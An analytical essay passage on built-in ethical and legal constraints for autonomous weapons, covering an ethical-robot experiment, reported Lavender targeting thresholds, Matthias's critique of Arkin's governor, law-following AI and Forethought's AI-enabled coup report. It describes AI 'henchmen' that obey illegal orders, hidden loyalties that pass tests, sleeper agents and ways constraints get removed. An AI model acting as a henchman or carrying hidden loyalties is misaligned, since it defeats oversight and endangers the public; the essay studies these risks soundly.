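A fixed minimum that no update can lower would help against extreme changes, but the law doesn't supply a number for it. Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war at the US Military Academy, writes in the Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024) that the standard is reasonable grounds to believe that the target is lawful, and that many factors bear on whether an attacker has met it. A minimum strict enough for a crowded city would block lawful shots at sea, and lowering it to allow those shots would leave the city with little protection. Somebody would also have to be able to correct the number if the camera changed, so it couldn't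 be completely fixed.

Even a perfect minimum certainty score would leave the definitions open to change. If an update extends "combatant" to police officers, a required score of 0.9 protects fewer people. An inspector who looks only at the numbers will find nothing wrong, because the required score is the same.

Rewriting a rule leaves a new version with a date and a signature, but so does a proper update. The log of the attack is even less helpful, because it records the shot as compliant, whereas after an override it would record a violation. An investigator would have to compare the old rules with the new ones and then find out why someone changed them.

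### A helpful robot and one line of code

An early experiment unrelated to warfare showed how small a rewrite can be. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) started from the shell game, in which a swindler hides a ball under a cup and a player bets on where it is. They imagined a robot assistant that can see the ball and steers the player to the right cup.

In the researchers' laboratory in Bristol, two 60-centimetre-tall humanoid robots played the person and the assistant, and two marked spots on the floor replaced the cups. At the start of each trial, the assistant received the correct answer, while the robot playing the person headed for a spot without knowing whether it was the right one.

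The assistant carried what the researchers call an ethical layer, which ran about once a second. It considered five actions: doing nothing, walking to the left or right spot, and pointing at the left or right spot. For each action it predicted where both robots would end up, on the assumption that the person would follow any advice. It then scored the result for each robot with this formula, where *d* is the robot's final distance from the wrong spot:

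*q = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−10(d − 0.25)</sup>)*

With *d* in metres, a robot scores about 0.08 if it ends on the wrong spot and almost 1 if it ends a metre away from it. One other line of code determined whose score counted, and the researchers changed only that line between experiments.

| Score the assistant tried to maximise | What it did |
|---|---|
| The person's score | Pointed out the right spot if the person was heading for the wrong one, and otherwise did not interfere |
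| Its own score | Went to the right spot itself and ignored the person |
| The person's score with a minus sign | Pointed to the wrong spot if the person was heading for the right one, and otherwise did nothing |

With the minus sign, the assistant's bad advice made the person lose and gained the assistant nothing. The assistant was using the same predictions that had made it helpful. Vanderelst and Winfield argue that any ethical robot that can foresee harm well enough to prevent it can also use that foresight to cause it. Arkin's governor uses casualty estimates to find the least harmful release position, and ranking those estimates in reverse would identify the most harmful one.

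The researchers owned the robots and wrote the code, so their experiment did not test how hard it would be for an outsider to reach the critical line. A robot programmed to accept advice stood in for the person, and a real player might stop listening after losing once or twice. Some systems, such as trained AI models, do not keep their values in one editable line, although whoever holds such a model can retrain it.

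Vanderelst and Winfield considered a technical remedy requiring a robot to confirm its ethical rules with a secure server and shut down if the check fails. They judged this feasible but unlikely to deter determined designers or hackers, and concluded that preventing misuse requires legislation. They did not test the server. Their verdict seems too broad for a weapon, since the check could well stop a gunner or a careless technician, though not whoever runs the server. In an army, that is likely to be the government that writes the rules.

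### Reported thresholds in Israeli targeting

Reports on the war in Gaza describe people changing both the level of certainty required before an attack and the number of civilian deaths permitted in it. The software in these reports was a decision aid, a tool that helps people choose targets. It was not an ethical governor and had no role in blocking strikes. According to IEMed (2025), a system called Gospel helped produce target profiles of fixed sites such as buildings, and one called Lavender helped produce profiles of people. Those profiles then went for analysis before any strike.

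In April 2024, +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call published an account of Lavender based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to the article, which the AI Incident Database's *‘Lavender’* (2024) reproduces, the system rated almost every person in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and people decided how high a rating made someone a potential target. A senior officer, identified as B., said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold". At its peak the system marked 37,000 people, but B. said the total kept changing with the definition of a Hamas operative. When the definition was broader, the system also picked out police officers and civil defence workers.

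Two of the officers said that in the first weeks of the war the army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative Lavender had marked, where previously it had permitted none for low-ranking militants. It reportedly authorised more than 100 for some senior commanders. B. said that the limit for junior operatives started at 15, fell to five after about a week and later rose again.

For comparison, the article cites the American general Peter Gersten on the campaign against Islamic State. He said that the limit on expected civilian deaths was typically zero for a low-level commander, and that he had needed special permission for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians. Armies other than Israel's therefore also set such limits as policy.

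The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied much of the account. They told the magazine that they assess the military advantage and expected civilian harm of each attack individually, and that an analyst must independently verify every target. They said in a response to the Guardian that their strikes follow the rules of proportionality and precaution. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) quotes their description of Lavender in that response as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources. The Washington Times (2024) quotes their denial, in the same response, that they use any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist".

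That last denial is hard to reconcile with a filmed lecture that +972 obtained. In 2023 the head of an Israeli military intelligence AI centre described a system that rated people by their similarity to known militants, and said "we rank the results and determine the threshold". However, the tool he described was first used in 2021 and may not have been Lavender. He also stressed that people make the final decisions.

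Schmitt largely accepts the IDF's description. He writes that neither Gospel nor Lavender estimates civilian harm, and that people decide separately whether an attack is proportionate. He acknowledges having no first-hand knowledge of how the IDF uses the systems. If he is right about the design, the reported limits of 15 and 20 were orders to people, not settings in Lavender.

Later reporting supports the account of the limits more than the account of the software. In December 2024 the New York Times reported that, immediately after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the army let mid-ranking officers order strikes that risked killing up to 20 civilians, according to Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* (2024). The Forward reported that the army told the newspaper it had changed its rules of engagement but had kept to the law. The newspaper also used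 data from Airwars, a conflict-monitoring group in London, whose *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* counts 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people. The claim that officers lowered Lavender's threshold on slow days still rests mainly on B.

David Omand, a former head of the British surveillance agency GCHQ, warned in The National (2024) against jumping to conclusions, because the Israeli military had not given outsiders access to its system. He said that if things were going wrong, it was because "human beings have the wrong rules", not because the machines were malfunctioning.

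An ethical governor would not have changed that. In Arkin's prototype, commanders could implement an order like the one of 7 October by raising the importance score of every low-ranking fighter, with proper authorisation. The governor would then allow more civilian deaths and report no violation. It might still enforce the new limit more strictly than tired officers would, and a limit can restrict what officers do. B. said that the reduction to five "made it really difficult for us to attack", because officers could not bomb a house while the whole family was at home. By his account, the army then raised the number again.

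## Whether an army or government would keep a constraint that binds it

An army that sets limits on its own weapons can usually change those limits. The philosopher Andreas Matthias thought this was fatal to Arkin's proposal in *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* (2011). He called the governor metaphor "dangerously misleading" because the owner of a steam engine and the owner of a weapon want different things from a governor.

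### Watt's governor and Arkin's

Watt's governor has two heavy balls on hinged arms, which the engine spins. As the engine speeds up, the balls swing outward and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine. An engine that runs too fast can tear itself apart, so the owner pays for the governor, keeps it in repair and has nothing to gain from jamming it.

Set out as premises, Matthias's argument about weapons runs like this:

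1. A steam engine's governor serves the interest of the engine's owner.
2. An ethical governor makes a difference only when it blocks a shot that the weapon's owner wants to take, so at that moment it works against the owner.
3. The owner, an army, also designs the governor and controls it.
4. Nobody who designs and controls a device will let it work reliably against their own interest.
5. Therefore nobody can rely on an ethical governor to restrain the army that owns it.

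Matthias defended the fourth premise in a German interview, *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden* (Reisener and Lehr, 2012). He argued that morality is supposed to let people decide impartially, but an impartial rule would sometimes favour the enemy. An army cannot allow that, he said, so it will install an interpretation of morality that favours its own side.

The second premise holds for some shots and fails for others. A haulage company that fits speed limiters to its lorries is restraining its drivers, who might otherwise speed to get home early. An army that does not want its gunners to shoot prisoners is in a similar position, and a governor that stops them serves the army. The third premise fails if a foreign supplier keeps control of the software. The fourth assumes that an owner can simply remove an unwanted constraint, but someone has to do that work, and it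 takes time.

Matthias concludes that the clash of interests makes effective control impossible under Arkin's design. This conclusion is convincing when a government has decided to break the law and maintains its own software, but it is much too strong when applied to a gunner or a captain.

### Rules and code that the public cannot read

Matthias also objects to how the rules are made. He told Reisener and Lehr that a secret circle of unelected military officials drafts the rules of engagement, and that nobody can identify these officials or hold them to account afterwards. A small group of programmers then turns the rules into code. He asks who has ever read, checked and approved that code. In every plan he knew of, neither the public nor the enemy, who has an obvious interest in being treated morally, could inspect it.

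Matthias takes an example from the rules for the Kosovo conflict that Arkin quotes in his book. One rule protects civilians and civilian objects. Another makes an enemy aircraft a legitimate target when it flies inside enemy territory. Matthias reads the second rule as covering airliners too, which would make it contradict the first. In Arkin's design the prohibition would take precedence, so the airliner should be safe. But a programmer still has to decide what counts as an enemy aircraft, and nobody outside the project would see that decision.

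Armies have long kept some rules of engagement secret from the public, but they have to explain them to the troops who will apply them. Any soldier who hears an order to treat every adult in a village as hostile can refuse it or tell someone. Automation removes this check because only a few programmers need to know about a rule written in code.

Matthias wants the whole programme open to the public and under democratic control, with independent third parties designing and building the moral modules. Full openness would help an enemy, who could place its guns just inside the limit if it knew exactly when a weapon would hold fire. An army could publish the prohibitions, which are mostly public law already, and keep the numerical thresholds secret. But a government that wanted to loosen the constraint quietly could then change the thresholds. Independent builders would only partly help with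 the third premise, because a government that owns the weapon can replace their module after delivery unless the builders also control the updates.

### What armies gain from restraint

Arkin argues that armies already want to comply with the law of war. He told Communications of the ACM that the military's main interest is winning wars, but that breaking the law has serious secondary consequences. It leads to war crimes charges, damages soldiers' morale and makes local populations more hostile. Armies train their troops to obey the law for these reasons, and Arkin thinks the same reasons apply to robots.

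This is a good reply to the second premise, because an unlawful shot that appeals to the person at the console can still harm the army. The army loses discipline if its units pick their own victims, and it loses legitimacy if the victims' neighbours join the other side. It therefore has its own interest in preventing such shots, which the governor is built to block.

But this interest is weaker in the governments whose victims would need the constraint most. War crimes charges deter only a government that thinks somebody could bring them, and local hostility matters less to a government that wants the population gone. A government that believes it is losing a war for survival may accept all three consequences.

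Military competition adds to the pressure on such constraints. In *Robots and respect* (2016), the philosopher Robert Sparrow describes three forces that push armies towards autonomous weapons. An enemy can jam or destroy the communications that remotely piloted weapons depend on, modern combat can demand decisions within seconds, and human operators get tired and cost money. He adds that a weapon that has to contact a person for ethical advice loses much of its speed and its ability to fight without a radio link. A governor on board the weapon avoids this drawback, so an army gives up less by keeping one than by requiring human approval, though it still loses the shots the governor blocks.

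Rivals could also give a government a reason to accept limits. Sparrow (2010), in *The Ethical Challenges of Military Robots*, found it hard to imagine the United States or Israel, then the leaders in robotic weapons, accepting restrictions before it suited them. He thought they might consider arms control once competitors could threaten them with similar weapons. He had in mind limits on features such as range, munitions and patrol time as well as autonomy, and a rival can observe at least some of these from outside. But a constraint written in software is much harder to observe, so a government that keeps one has less hope of getting anything in return.

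### The smoke-screen charge

The US Army seems to have shown less interest in Arkin's governor than his claim that armies want compliance would suggest. He admitted to Communications of the ACM that the project was "a hard sell". The Pentagon gave him far less money for it than for any of his earlier grants, which he suggested might reflect the department's limited enthusiasm for the subject.

Some critics suspect that the ethical governor is a smoke-screen, and that the military benefits from the idea without needing the device, because the idea makes autonomous weapons look acceptable while their development goes ahead. Matthias made a version of this charge to Reisener and Lehr, saying it was no wonder that Arkin reported successes and wanted to reassure the public, since the US Army had paid for his research. Asaro (2010), in *Military Robots and Just War Theory*, warned his fellow philosophers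 more broadly that others could use their work to justify some terrible new weapon. *The Robots of Deon* (2026), a philosopher's blog post, notes that a promise of ethical killing machines might calm a public raised on Frankenstein, and lists actually restraining the machines as a separate reason for the work.

Arkin's funding is a reason to check his claims, but it doesn't make them false. He was open about the prototype's limits, and people who disagree with his conclusions have taken his argument seriously. Sparrow supports a ban on autonomous weapons, but he thinks the ethical case for using them in restricted settings with few civilians, such as anti-submarine warfare, is stronger than critics have acknowledged. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* calls Arkin's the most compelling case that autonomous weapons could bring moral gains.

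The small grant is weak evidence either way. A department that wanted a publicity campaign would probably have spent more, but an army benefits from reassuring people even if it never installs a governor. The charge can also be right about a government even if Arkin is sincere, for instance if a defence ministry cites ethical governors in support of weapons that have none, or that have one the ministry can edit without telling anybody. A sensible response is to give a government no credit for a constraint until outsiders can examine it.

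### Lawful governments and their subordinates

Matthias's argument leads to a wider dilemma. Legal constraints built into weapons seem to achieve nothing, because a lawful government hardly needs them to stop it from committing war crimes and a lawless government will remove them.

Asaro says that the justification for building up military power always depends on the morality of the people who wield it. He adds that more ethical robots would not by themselves give us more ethical wars, because the decision to go to war can be unjust. A government could keep every rule in its drones throughout a war of aggression, and no constraint on individual attacks would make that war just.

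But the dilemma assumes that everyone in a government has the same intentions. In the Iraq survey, about one in ten troops admitted mistreating noncombatants, although their government had trained them not to. Sparrow, who rejects much of Arkin's case, finds persuasive his argument that soldiers are quite bad at behaving ethically in war. A lawful government therefore has a reason to want a device that constrains its subordinates.

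Even Asaro likes the governor as a safety mechanism, one that warns people of a mistake and that they must override before they can fire. He doubts that it would improve anyone's character, and asks whether a gun that will not fire at innocent people would make him more ethical or just less likely to shoot them. Innocent people would benefit even if it only made him less likely to shoot them.

Putting all the blame on subordinates is risky. *Mors Ex Machina* remarks that mainstream accounts present an organisation's ethics as constantly endangered by the moral failings of individual members. Such accounts are convenient for whoever runs the organisation. In an interview with Ubois for the Fondazione Bassetti, Arkin himself pointed to a superior officer's command when he described footage of an attack that seemed to him to go too far.

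A lawful government should keep control of the constraint well above the people it is meant to restrain. The constraint may hold against a brigade's gunners but not its commander if the brigade's headquarters can approve new rules, and may hold against the commander too if only the defence ministry can approve them. But a distant ministry will be slower to correct a rule that is getting soldiers killed.

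### How a government loosens a rule by degrees

A government can also loosen a constraint in small steps without ever deciding on the total change. Suppose a drone may not fire within 500 metres of a hospital. After an enemy rocket team escapes by staying just inside the limit, the ministry cuts the distance by a tenth. The new distance still looks generous, and the next request to cut it is just as reasonable. After ten such cuts, each taking a tenth off the current limit, the drone can fire 174 metres from a hospital.

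Each official has approved a change of only 10 percent, but together the changes have shrunk the protected distance by 65 percent, even if none of them intended it. Loosening is not inevitable, since the limits on civilian deaths that Israeli officers described moved down as well as up. But a government under pressure will hear more complaints about the shots it did not take than about those it did.

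The constraint does not prevent this kind of drift, but an auditor can trace the drift through the dated versions, which nobody could do with an unwritten custom among gunners. A lawful government that worries about its own future conduct has a reason to want such a record, though the record is useful only while somebody in authority still cares what it contains.

### What a lawless government needs in order to remove it

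The other half of the dilemma assumes that a lawless government can remove a constraint as soon as it wants to. This assumption is weakest for a regime that inherits weapons whose constraints it did not write. After a revolution or the break-up of a state, the signing keys may be in another capital, the engineers may have fled and a foreign supplier may refuse to work for the new rulers. Ukraine was in a similar position when it inherited Soviet nuclear warheads without the codes to use them. An elected leader who turns against the law does not have this difficulty, because he takes over the keys, the engineers and the supplier's contract along with the weapons.

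A leader who wants to remove a legal constraint from a weapon needs engineers to cooperate. Matthias's strongest objection to military robots is that people sometimes refuse orders. He reminded Reisener and Lehr of Germans who saved lives by disobeying orders under the Third Reich, and of people in the Arab Spring who would not shoot at their fellow citizens, where a robot that followed every order would have fired. Asaro similarly argues that robot armies could let smaller groups dominate larger populations, or commit genocide with fewer human collaborators.

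Matthias concludes that such robots should not exist. If a state builds them anyway, a built-in constraint means that someone has to remove it, and the people asked to do so could refuse. They would be a handful of specialists instead of thousands of soldiers, working in an office far from anyone they might pity. This protects victims less than an army of human soldiers would, but more than a robot army with no constraint to remove. Proposals for law-following AI would have the machine refuse illegal orders too, even from the people it serves.

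Specialists can obstruct a government by refusing to do the work or by talking about it. Refusal stops the removal only if nobody else can do the job, so a government with plenty of programmers can dismiss the ones who object. Talking is different, because one person is enough. Suppose that removing a constraint takes 20 people and each has an independent 5 percent chance of alerting a judge or a journalist. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

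*1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.64, or 64 percent*

With a team of four, the chance falls to 19 percent. In practice, the individual chances would not be independent, since a government would pick people it trusted and could threaten their families. But the calculation still shows why team size matters. An engineer who makes a constraint easy to maintain, so that two people can update it in an afternoon, also makes it easy to remove in secret. Arkin's governor is a bolt-on component, so removing it might not take many people.

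### What a sixty-day delay can do

Time matters for the same reason. Imagine a fleet of armed drones whose constraint takes sixty days to remove, because the new software needs testing and someone must load it by hand at dozens of bases. A group of generals wants to use the drones to seize power. Let *D* be the number of days that removal takes, *N* the number of days before the operation on which the generals start the removal, and *L* the length of the operation. The constraint then holds for this many days of the operation:

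*min(L, max(0, D − N))*

In words, it holds until the removal is finished or the operation is over, whichever comes first.

| Operation | Length | Removal starts | Days on which the constraint holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure of power, decided on the day | 7 days | The same day | All 7 |
| Seizure of power, with some preparation | 7 days | 56 days before | The first 4 |
| Campaign planned for a year | 180 days | 365 days before | None |
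| War that breaks out without warning | 365 days | The same day | The first 60 |

Generals who improvise will have to do without the drones, or at least without the shots that the constraint forbids, because the week that decides the outcome will be over before they can remove the constraint. But a government that spends a year planning a campaign against a minority can schedule the removal in advance and lose nothing.

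The example depends on several assumptions:

- The plotters have no unconstrained weapons at hand.
- They need the drones for something that the rules forbid, such as firing on unarmed crowds.
- They cannot get the same result faster by using an override or by labelling the crowds as combatants.
- Extra money, staff or threats cannot shorten the sixty days.
- They cannot start early without being noticed.

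The first assumption is the hardest to meet. Armies have plenty of rifles and tanks without built-in legal constraints, and plotters with loyal troops can use those. But those weapons need soldiers willing to fire, and some may refuse, as some did in the Arab Spring. A delay on the drones matters most when plotters have too few willing soldiers and hope machines will make up the difference. It will matter more in armies that have replaced many of their soldiers with machines.

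How much the delay helps against people who plan ahead depends on the last assumption. Sensible plotters would start the removal at least sixty days before they acted, which would give everyone else two months to find out. Somebody probably will if 20 specialists have to take part, but perhaps nobody will if the removal looks like a routine update. A warning also helps only if a court, a parliament or another part of the army can and will act on it before the sixty days are up.

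The same wait would also delay honest corrections. An army that learned its drones were mistaking ambulances for troop carriers could not leave the fault in place for two months. It could let changes that block more shots take effect at once and delay only those that permit more, but commanders would object to that delay as soon as a faulty rule stopped their drones from defending a convoy. They would ask for an emergency procedure, and the generals in the example would then try to use it.

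## Designing machines to refuse unlawful orders from a government

Generals who have to wait sixty days for their drones could spend the time preparing a legal case for using them. Some writers want machines that would refuse unlawful orders even when they are backed by such a case or given by a head of state. The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh bases this position on the ideal of the rule of law, under which a country's rulers have to follow the same known rules as everybody else.

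### MacIntosh's case for deciding in advance

MacIntosh (2016) points out in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality* that people who administer the law are biased, weak-willed and easily tired. Engineers could build robots without those failings, so he thinks anyone who values the rule of law should want machines to administer and enforce as much of the law as possible. Fallible people would still write the programs, but unlike soldiers deciding under fire, they could take their time and have judges, legislators and interest groups check the work.

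In one of his examples, the constraints apply to a whole army. A state wants to arm one side in a civil war but fears that its ally would also use the weapons to take revenge for earlier religious conflicts. The state could instead send autonomous weapons that it has programmed to help the ally win but to refuse to carry out reprisals. Matthias's objection that an army will never let a governor work against it has less force here, because the ally does not control the program.

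*Firing, Forgetting and How Rule-of-Law-Values Require Automation of the Rule of Law* (MacIntosh, 2014), an earlier draft, argues that such a machine should be hard to redirect once activated. It describes a commander who thinks most clearly before an operation and expects confusion or temptation once it starts. On this account, she does better to activate the weapon and leave it alone, and a radio link for recalling it would also give the enemy something to hack. New facts can justify changing the plan, such as a much higher death toll than she predicted, but compassion that she foresaw at the start cannot.

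This reasoning applies equally to a weapon built to follow the law and a weapon built to complete an attack. A weapon that can refuse a general's order to shoot prisoners could instead be programmed to refuse an order to call off an air strike the general now regrets. MacIntosh's examples include the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which he presents as a decision to save more lives than the bombs took, despite the horror of carrying it out. He considers the objection that people learn morally from facing what they are about to do, and replies that they can often study film and interview witnesses afterwards, but learning afterwards does not help anyone the weapon has already killed.

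He also assumes that the person making the commitment has morally acceptable goals. A government planning a crime lacks such goals and would willingly commit its machines to the crime in advance. Constraining such a government requires a machine that follows the law regardless of what its owner has decided.

### Law-following AI and AI henchmen

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes AI agents that refuse illegal orders. It defines AI agents as systems that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer. The person who instructs an agent is its principal, and a loyal agent consistently acts for the principal's benefit as instructed. A law-following AI is loyal only within the law, while an "AI henchman" breaks the law whenever doing so serves its principal.

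A henchman would still obey most laws most of the time. O'Keefe and colleagues compare it to a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit because he could lose his cargo in a traffic stop. This makes henchmen hard to identify by testing, since an agent may obey the law only when breaking it offers no advantage.

AI agents that break the law are arguably most worrying when they work for a government. An official who breaks the law risks prison or a lawsuit, but an AI agent risks neither. If a human prison warden punished a rude prisoner by secretly stopping his medicine, and the prisoner went blind, he could sue the warden. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same, US civil rights law would give him no person to sue, and the state might have immunity.

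In a hypothetical military example set in 2032, a president who is losing an election secretly orders a team of AI agents to kill her opponent. The agents hack his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge, killing everyone on board. A soldier given that order would have a duty to disobey it. A henchman would consider only the consequences for the president, which might be slight. In 2024 the US Supreme Court gave presidents immunity for acts within their exclusive constitutional powers, and dissenting justices warned that this could cover an order to assassinate a rival. Other lawyers dispute that reading, but a president who believed it might take the risk.

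O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to impose duties directly on AI agents and to require that agents be designed to obey them. In high-stakes settings, especially government, anyone deploying an agent would first have to demonstrate that it follows the law. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) specify in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* that it must do so even when instructed not to. The duties would cover core parts of constitutional, criminal and tort law, but perhaps not every minor rule. As further safeguards, courts could cancel official directives that came from AI henchmen, meaning agents that would break the law on instruction, and chips could be designed not to run agents without a certificate.

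Unlike Arkin's governor, which needs a programmer to translate each rule into logic, these law-following agents would read statutes and court decisions in ordinary language and keep up with changes. In a 2023 test, the language model GPT-4 applied legal rules to facts correctly 82.2 percent of the time, but the models tested recalled the rules correctly only 59.2 percent of the time overall. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that such scores are too low and rely on models continuing to improve.

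The proposal mainly concerns office work and hacking, since it treats robotics as a separate field. But it also says that government agents might operate military drones or give orders to soldiers, and that a henchman in either position could do a great deal of harm.

### Military AI that one person could command

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, examines how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power. If robots obeyed one person, plotters would not need to win over soldiers. This would be true even if the robots replaced only part of an army, because a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when they could keep other forces from intervening.

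Robots that obey illegal orders could be built without anyone intending it. In one of the report's scenarios, tension with a rival power leads officials to buy robot soldiers in a hurry. The head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state but give no clear guidance on which comes first, so the robots sometimes carry out his illegal orders.

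Forethought recommends several rules for military systems:

- Developers should train AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to take part in coups.
- No single person should be able to direct enough military AI to seize power. Orders should pass through several officials, or need the approval of several senior ones, possibly with a judicial veto.
- Armies should develop their systems with AI from several independent companies.
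- Separate rules should ban acts that could enable a coup without being technically illegal.

One proposal is for autonomous weapons to refuse some orders even when a military leader insists that the orders are legal. Its proponents admit that people may be reluctant to trust a machine with that judgment. They note that current military AI only follows instructions, and its human operators are responsible for legal compliance.

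The third rule addresses hidden loyalties. An AI system with a hidden loyalty appears to serve the army but secretly serves someone else, most likely the head of the company that developed it. That person might replace the company's engineers with obedient AI systems and order them to build the loyalty into the next generation of systems. Each generation could pass it on until one designed weapons. The army might then test the weapons thoroughly and find nothing, because the tampering happened long before the army was involved.

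Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", AI models that hide their real aims until they can act on them. Forethought describes today's versions as basic and easy to discover, and thinks it would currently be very hard to put one into a major AI system unnoticed. But a hidden loyalty would defeat the other legal constraints built into a weapon. A drone with one could refuse every illegal order in its tests, including the president's, and still obey a company executive during a coup.

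Using several suppliers would help most if they checked one another's work. If each supplier built its own share of the fleet without such checks, one disloyal share might be enough to seize power, for the same reason that a few battalions have been.

Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards, but replies that a government cannot change a supplier's contract on its own and that some leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity came up. The second reply is persuasive for opportunists but, as with the sixty-day delay, not for leaders who plan ahead.

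### When the government's lawyers approve the order

All of these proposals need a law whose meaning stays fixed while a government tries to get around it. MacIntosh himself doubts that law is like that. It may consist of clear rules that a machine can apply literally, or it may be a continuing argument over ambiguous rules, in which a judge can find support for several answers to the same question. He suggests that a machine could handle the second kind by choosing among the parties' readings at random until it found one it could defend from statutes and earlier cases. He thinks this could be a livable system of law. In a weapon it would be alarming, because a government could keep resubmitting its order until the machine happened to choose a reading that allowed it.

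In the United States, the president can decide how the executive branch must interpret the law. The president usually delegates this power to the attorney general, who delegates it to the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. In August 2002 that office advised the CIA that waterboarding a prisoner would not break the US law against torture. It withdrew its general opinion on that law in 2004. An AI agent that treated the office's opinions as binding would have accepted the advice while it stood.

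O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require AI agents to reject the president's interpretation of the law. If the agents must accept it, a president who wants to kill an opponent needs only a compliant lawyer to classify the opponent as an enemy fighter. If they may reject it, a machine's interpretation, and indirectly that of the people who trained it, takes precedence over that of an elected government's lawyers. Contracts that allow an army "any lawful use" of an AI model also leave open who decides what is lawful.

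O'Keefe and colleagues consider having the agent predict how a court would rule, which would tie its decision to a human institution with recognised authority. The agent would have to ignore improper ways of winning, such as bribing the judge or obtaining a pardon. However, many rules that bind a government are unlikely ever to come before a court, which leaves little to base a prediction on. A court also could not rule on an order to fire within the next minute before the agent had to act.

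Courts also disagree with each other. If a single district judge could change the law for every AI agent in the country, that judge's eccentric opinions would suddenly matter a great deal. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes to a panel of judges picked at random from around the country. Suppose that one judge in ten would approve a particular abuse. A randomly chosen judge approves it 10 percent of the time, while the chance that at least two judges on a panel of three approve it is:

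*3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8 percent*

A government that could choose its own judge would do much better than 10 percent, so selecting judges at random matters as much as the size of the panel. Neither safeguard helps if the government has appointed most of the judges.

Emergency powers are a harder problem because they can change the law. A decree might lawfully ban gatherings that were legal the day before, and a law-following AI would then have to enforce the ban. A decree cannot repeal the law of war's ban on attacking civilians, but it can describe a protest as an armed uprising, and the government can then argue that the protesters are fighters. Forethought expects less scrutiny in a crisis, and warns that leaders could use AI to write justifications that persuade military systems to support a coup.

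A leader may not need to break the law. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes a prediction that an AI system told to make the maximum profit legally would find loopholes that humans could not comprehend. A system told to keep a president in office legally could search the constitution for similar loopholes. Legislators also wrote existing laws with people in mind. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that some acts are harmless when a person does them but harmful at an AI system's speed and scale, and that legal ideas such as intent are hard to apply to machines.

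Researchers have not settled these questions. More than forty scholars discussed law-following AI at a workshop in August 2025, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises their ideas without trying to state a consensus.

### One order under two kinds of constraint

Designers could avoid much of this interpretation by giving a weapon a short list of fixed prohibitions. Suppose a president who has just lost an election orders armed drones to fire into a crowd outside parliament. Some drones are instructed to "obey the law" and can consult statutes, decrees and court rulings. The others have a single prohibition, "never fire at a person who is not holding a weapon". The first three rows of the table cover this order, and the last two cover variations on it.

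| Situation | "Obey the law" | Fixed prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| The crowd is unarmed and the president gives no legal reason | Refuses | Refuses |
| A decree calls the protest an armed uprising, and government lawyers approve the order | Depends on whether the drone accepts the lawyers' reading | Refuses |
| Two courts disagree about whether the decree is valid | Depends on which court the drone follows | Refuses |
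| The order is to stop a lorry full of explosives, whose driver is not holding a weapon | Fires if the law permits it | Refuses, even if the shot is lawful |
| The order is to block the doors of parliament without firing | Refuses if this is illegal | Obeys |

The fixed prohibition is harder for the president's lawyers to get around because they can dispute only whether the people are holding weapons. The president could still give the drone false information about that. But the prohibition also stops the drone from saving people from the lorry, and it does not prevent a coup that the plotters can carry out without shooting.

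Forethought's combination of a general duty to follow the law with some separate bans would cover both the blocked doors and the crowd. It would not solve the problem of the lorry, because a drone with both constraints refuses any action that either one forbids. The list of bans therefore has to be short and limited to acts that a lawful government would hardly ever need. "Never fire on members of parliament in session" is a better candidate than a rule protecting everyone who is unarmed, though it protects far fewer people.

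### A constraint that no election can change

If nobody can amend the list of orders a machine must refuse, whoever writes it has power over every later government, whether that is a company's engineers or an outgoing government. Suppose a ruling party expects to lose an election and has a friendly militia in a border province. It adds a rule that drones may never use force there, and presents the rule as a protection for civilians. The opposition wins the election. When the militia attacks a town in the province, the new government cannot order the drones to defend it.

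A permanent rule would also lock in mistakes and outdated readings of the law, such as the Pentagon's position on civilian status before its 2023 update. Even a rule that states the law correctly may not be enough. MacIntosh argues that understanding the law includes knowing that one should sometimes break it, so a robot that obeys blindly has not fully understood it. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop.

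Proponents of law-following AI answer the democratic objection mainly by arguing that a duty to follow the law leaves the law's content to legislatures and courts. When a legislature amends a statute, a law-following AI should change its behaviour without anybody editing the weapon. Proponents contrast this with values that a company chooses for its AI. In early 2024, for example, Google's image generator produced racially diverse pictures of German soldiers from 1943, and critics accused the company of building its own politics into the product.

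This is a good answer for legislatures, but it helps less when a president and a legislature disagree about what the law already says. O'Keefe and colleagues quote the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who writes that law is legitimate only when its interpreter is "democratically appointed or subject to democratic critique". A drone meets neither condition unless a human court can correct it. The answer also doesn't help with a fixed list, which stays the same when the statute changes.

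Designers can also limit what a machine does when it refuses an order. It could stand down without arresting the president, fighting loyal troops or putting itself under the opposition's command. If the order was lawful, the government could still use human soldiers, so a mistaken refusal would reduce its firepower but not its authority. O'Keefe and colleagues quote a suggestion from *AI 2027*, a forecast of how advanced AI might develop, that military AI could stay out of real constitutional crises and leave them to the human military.

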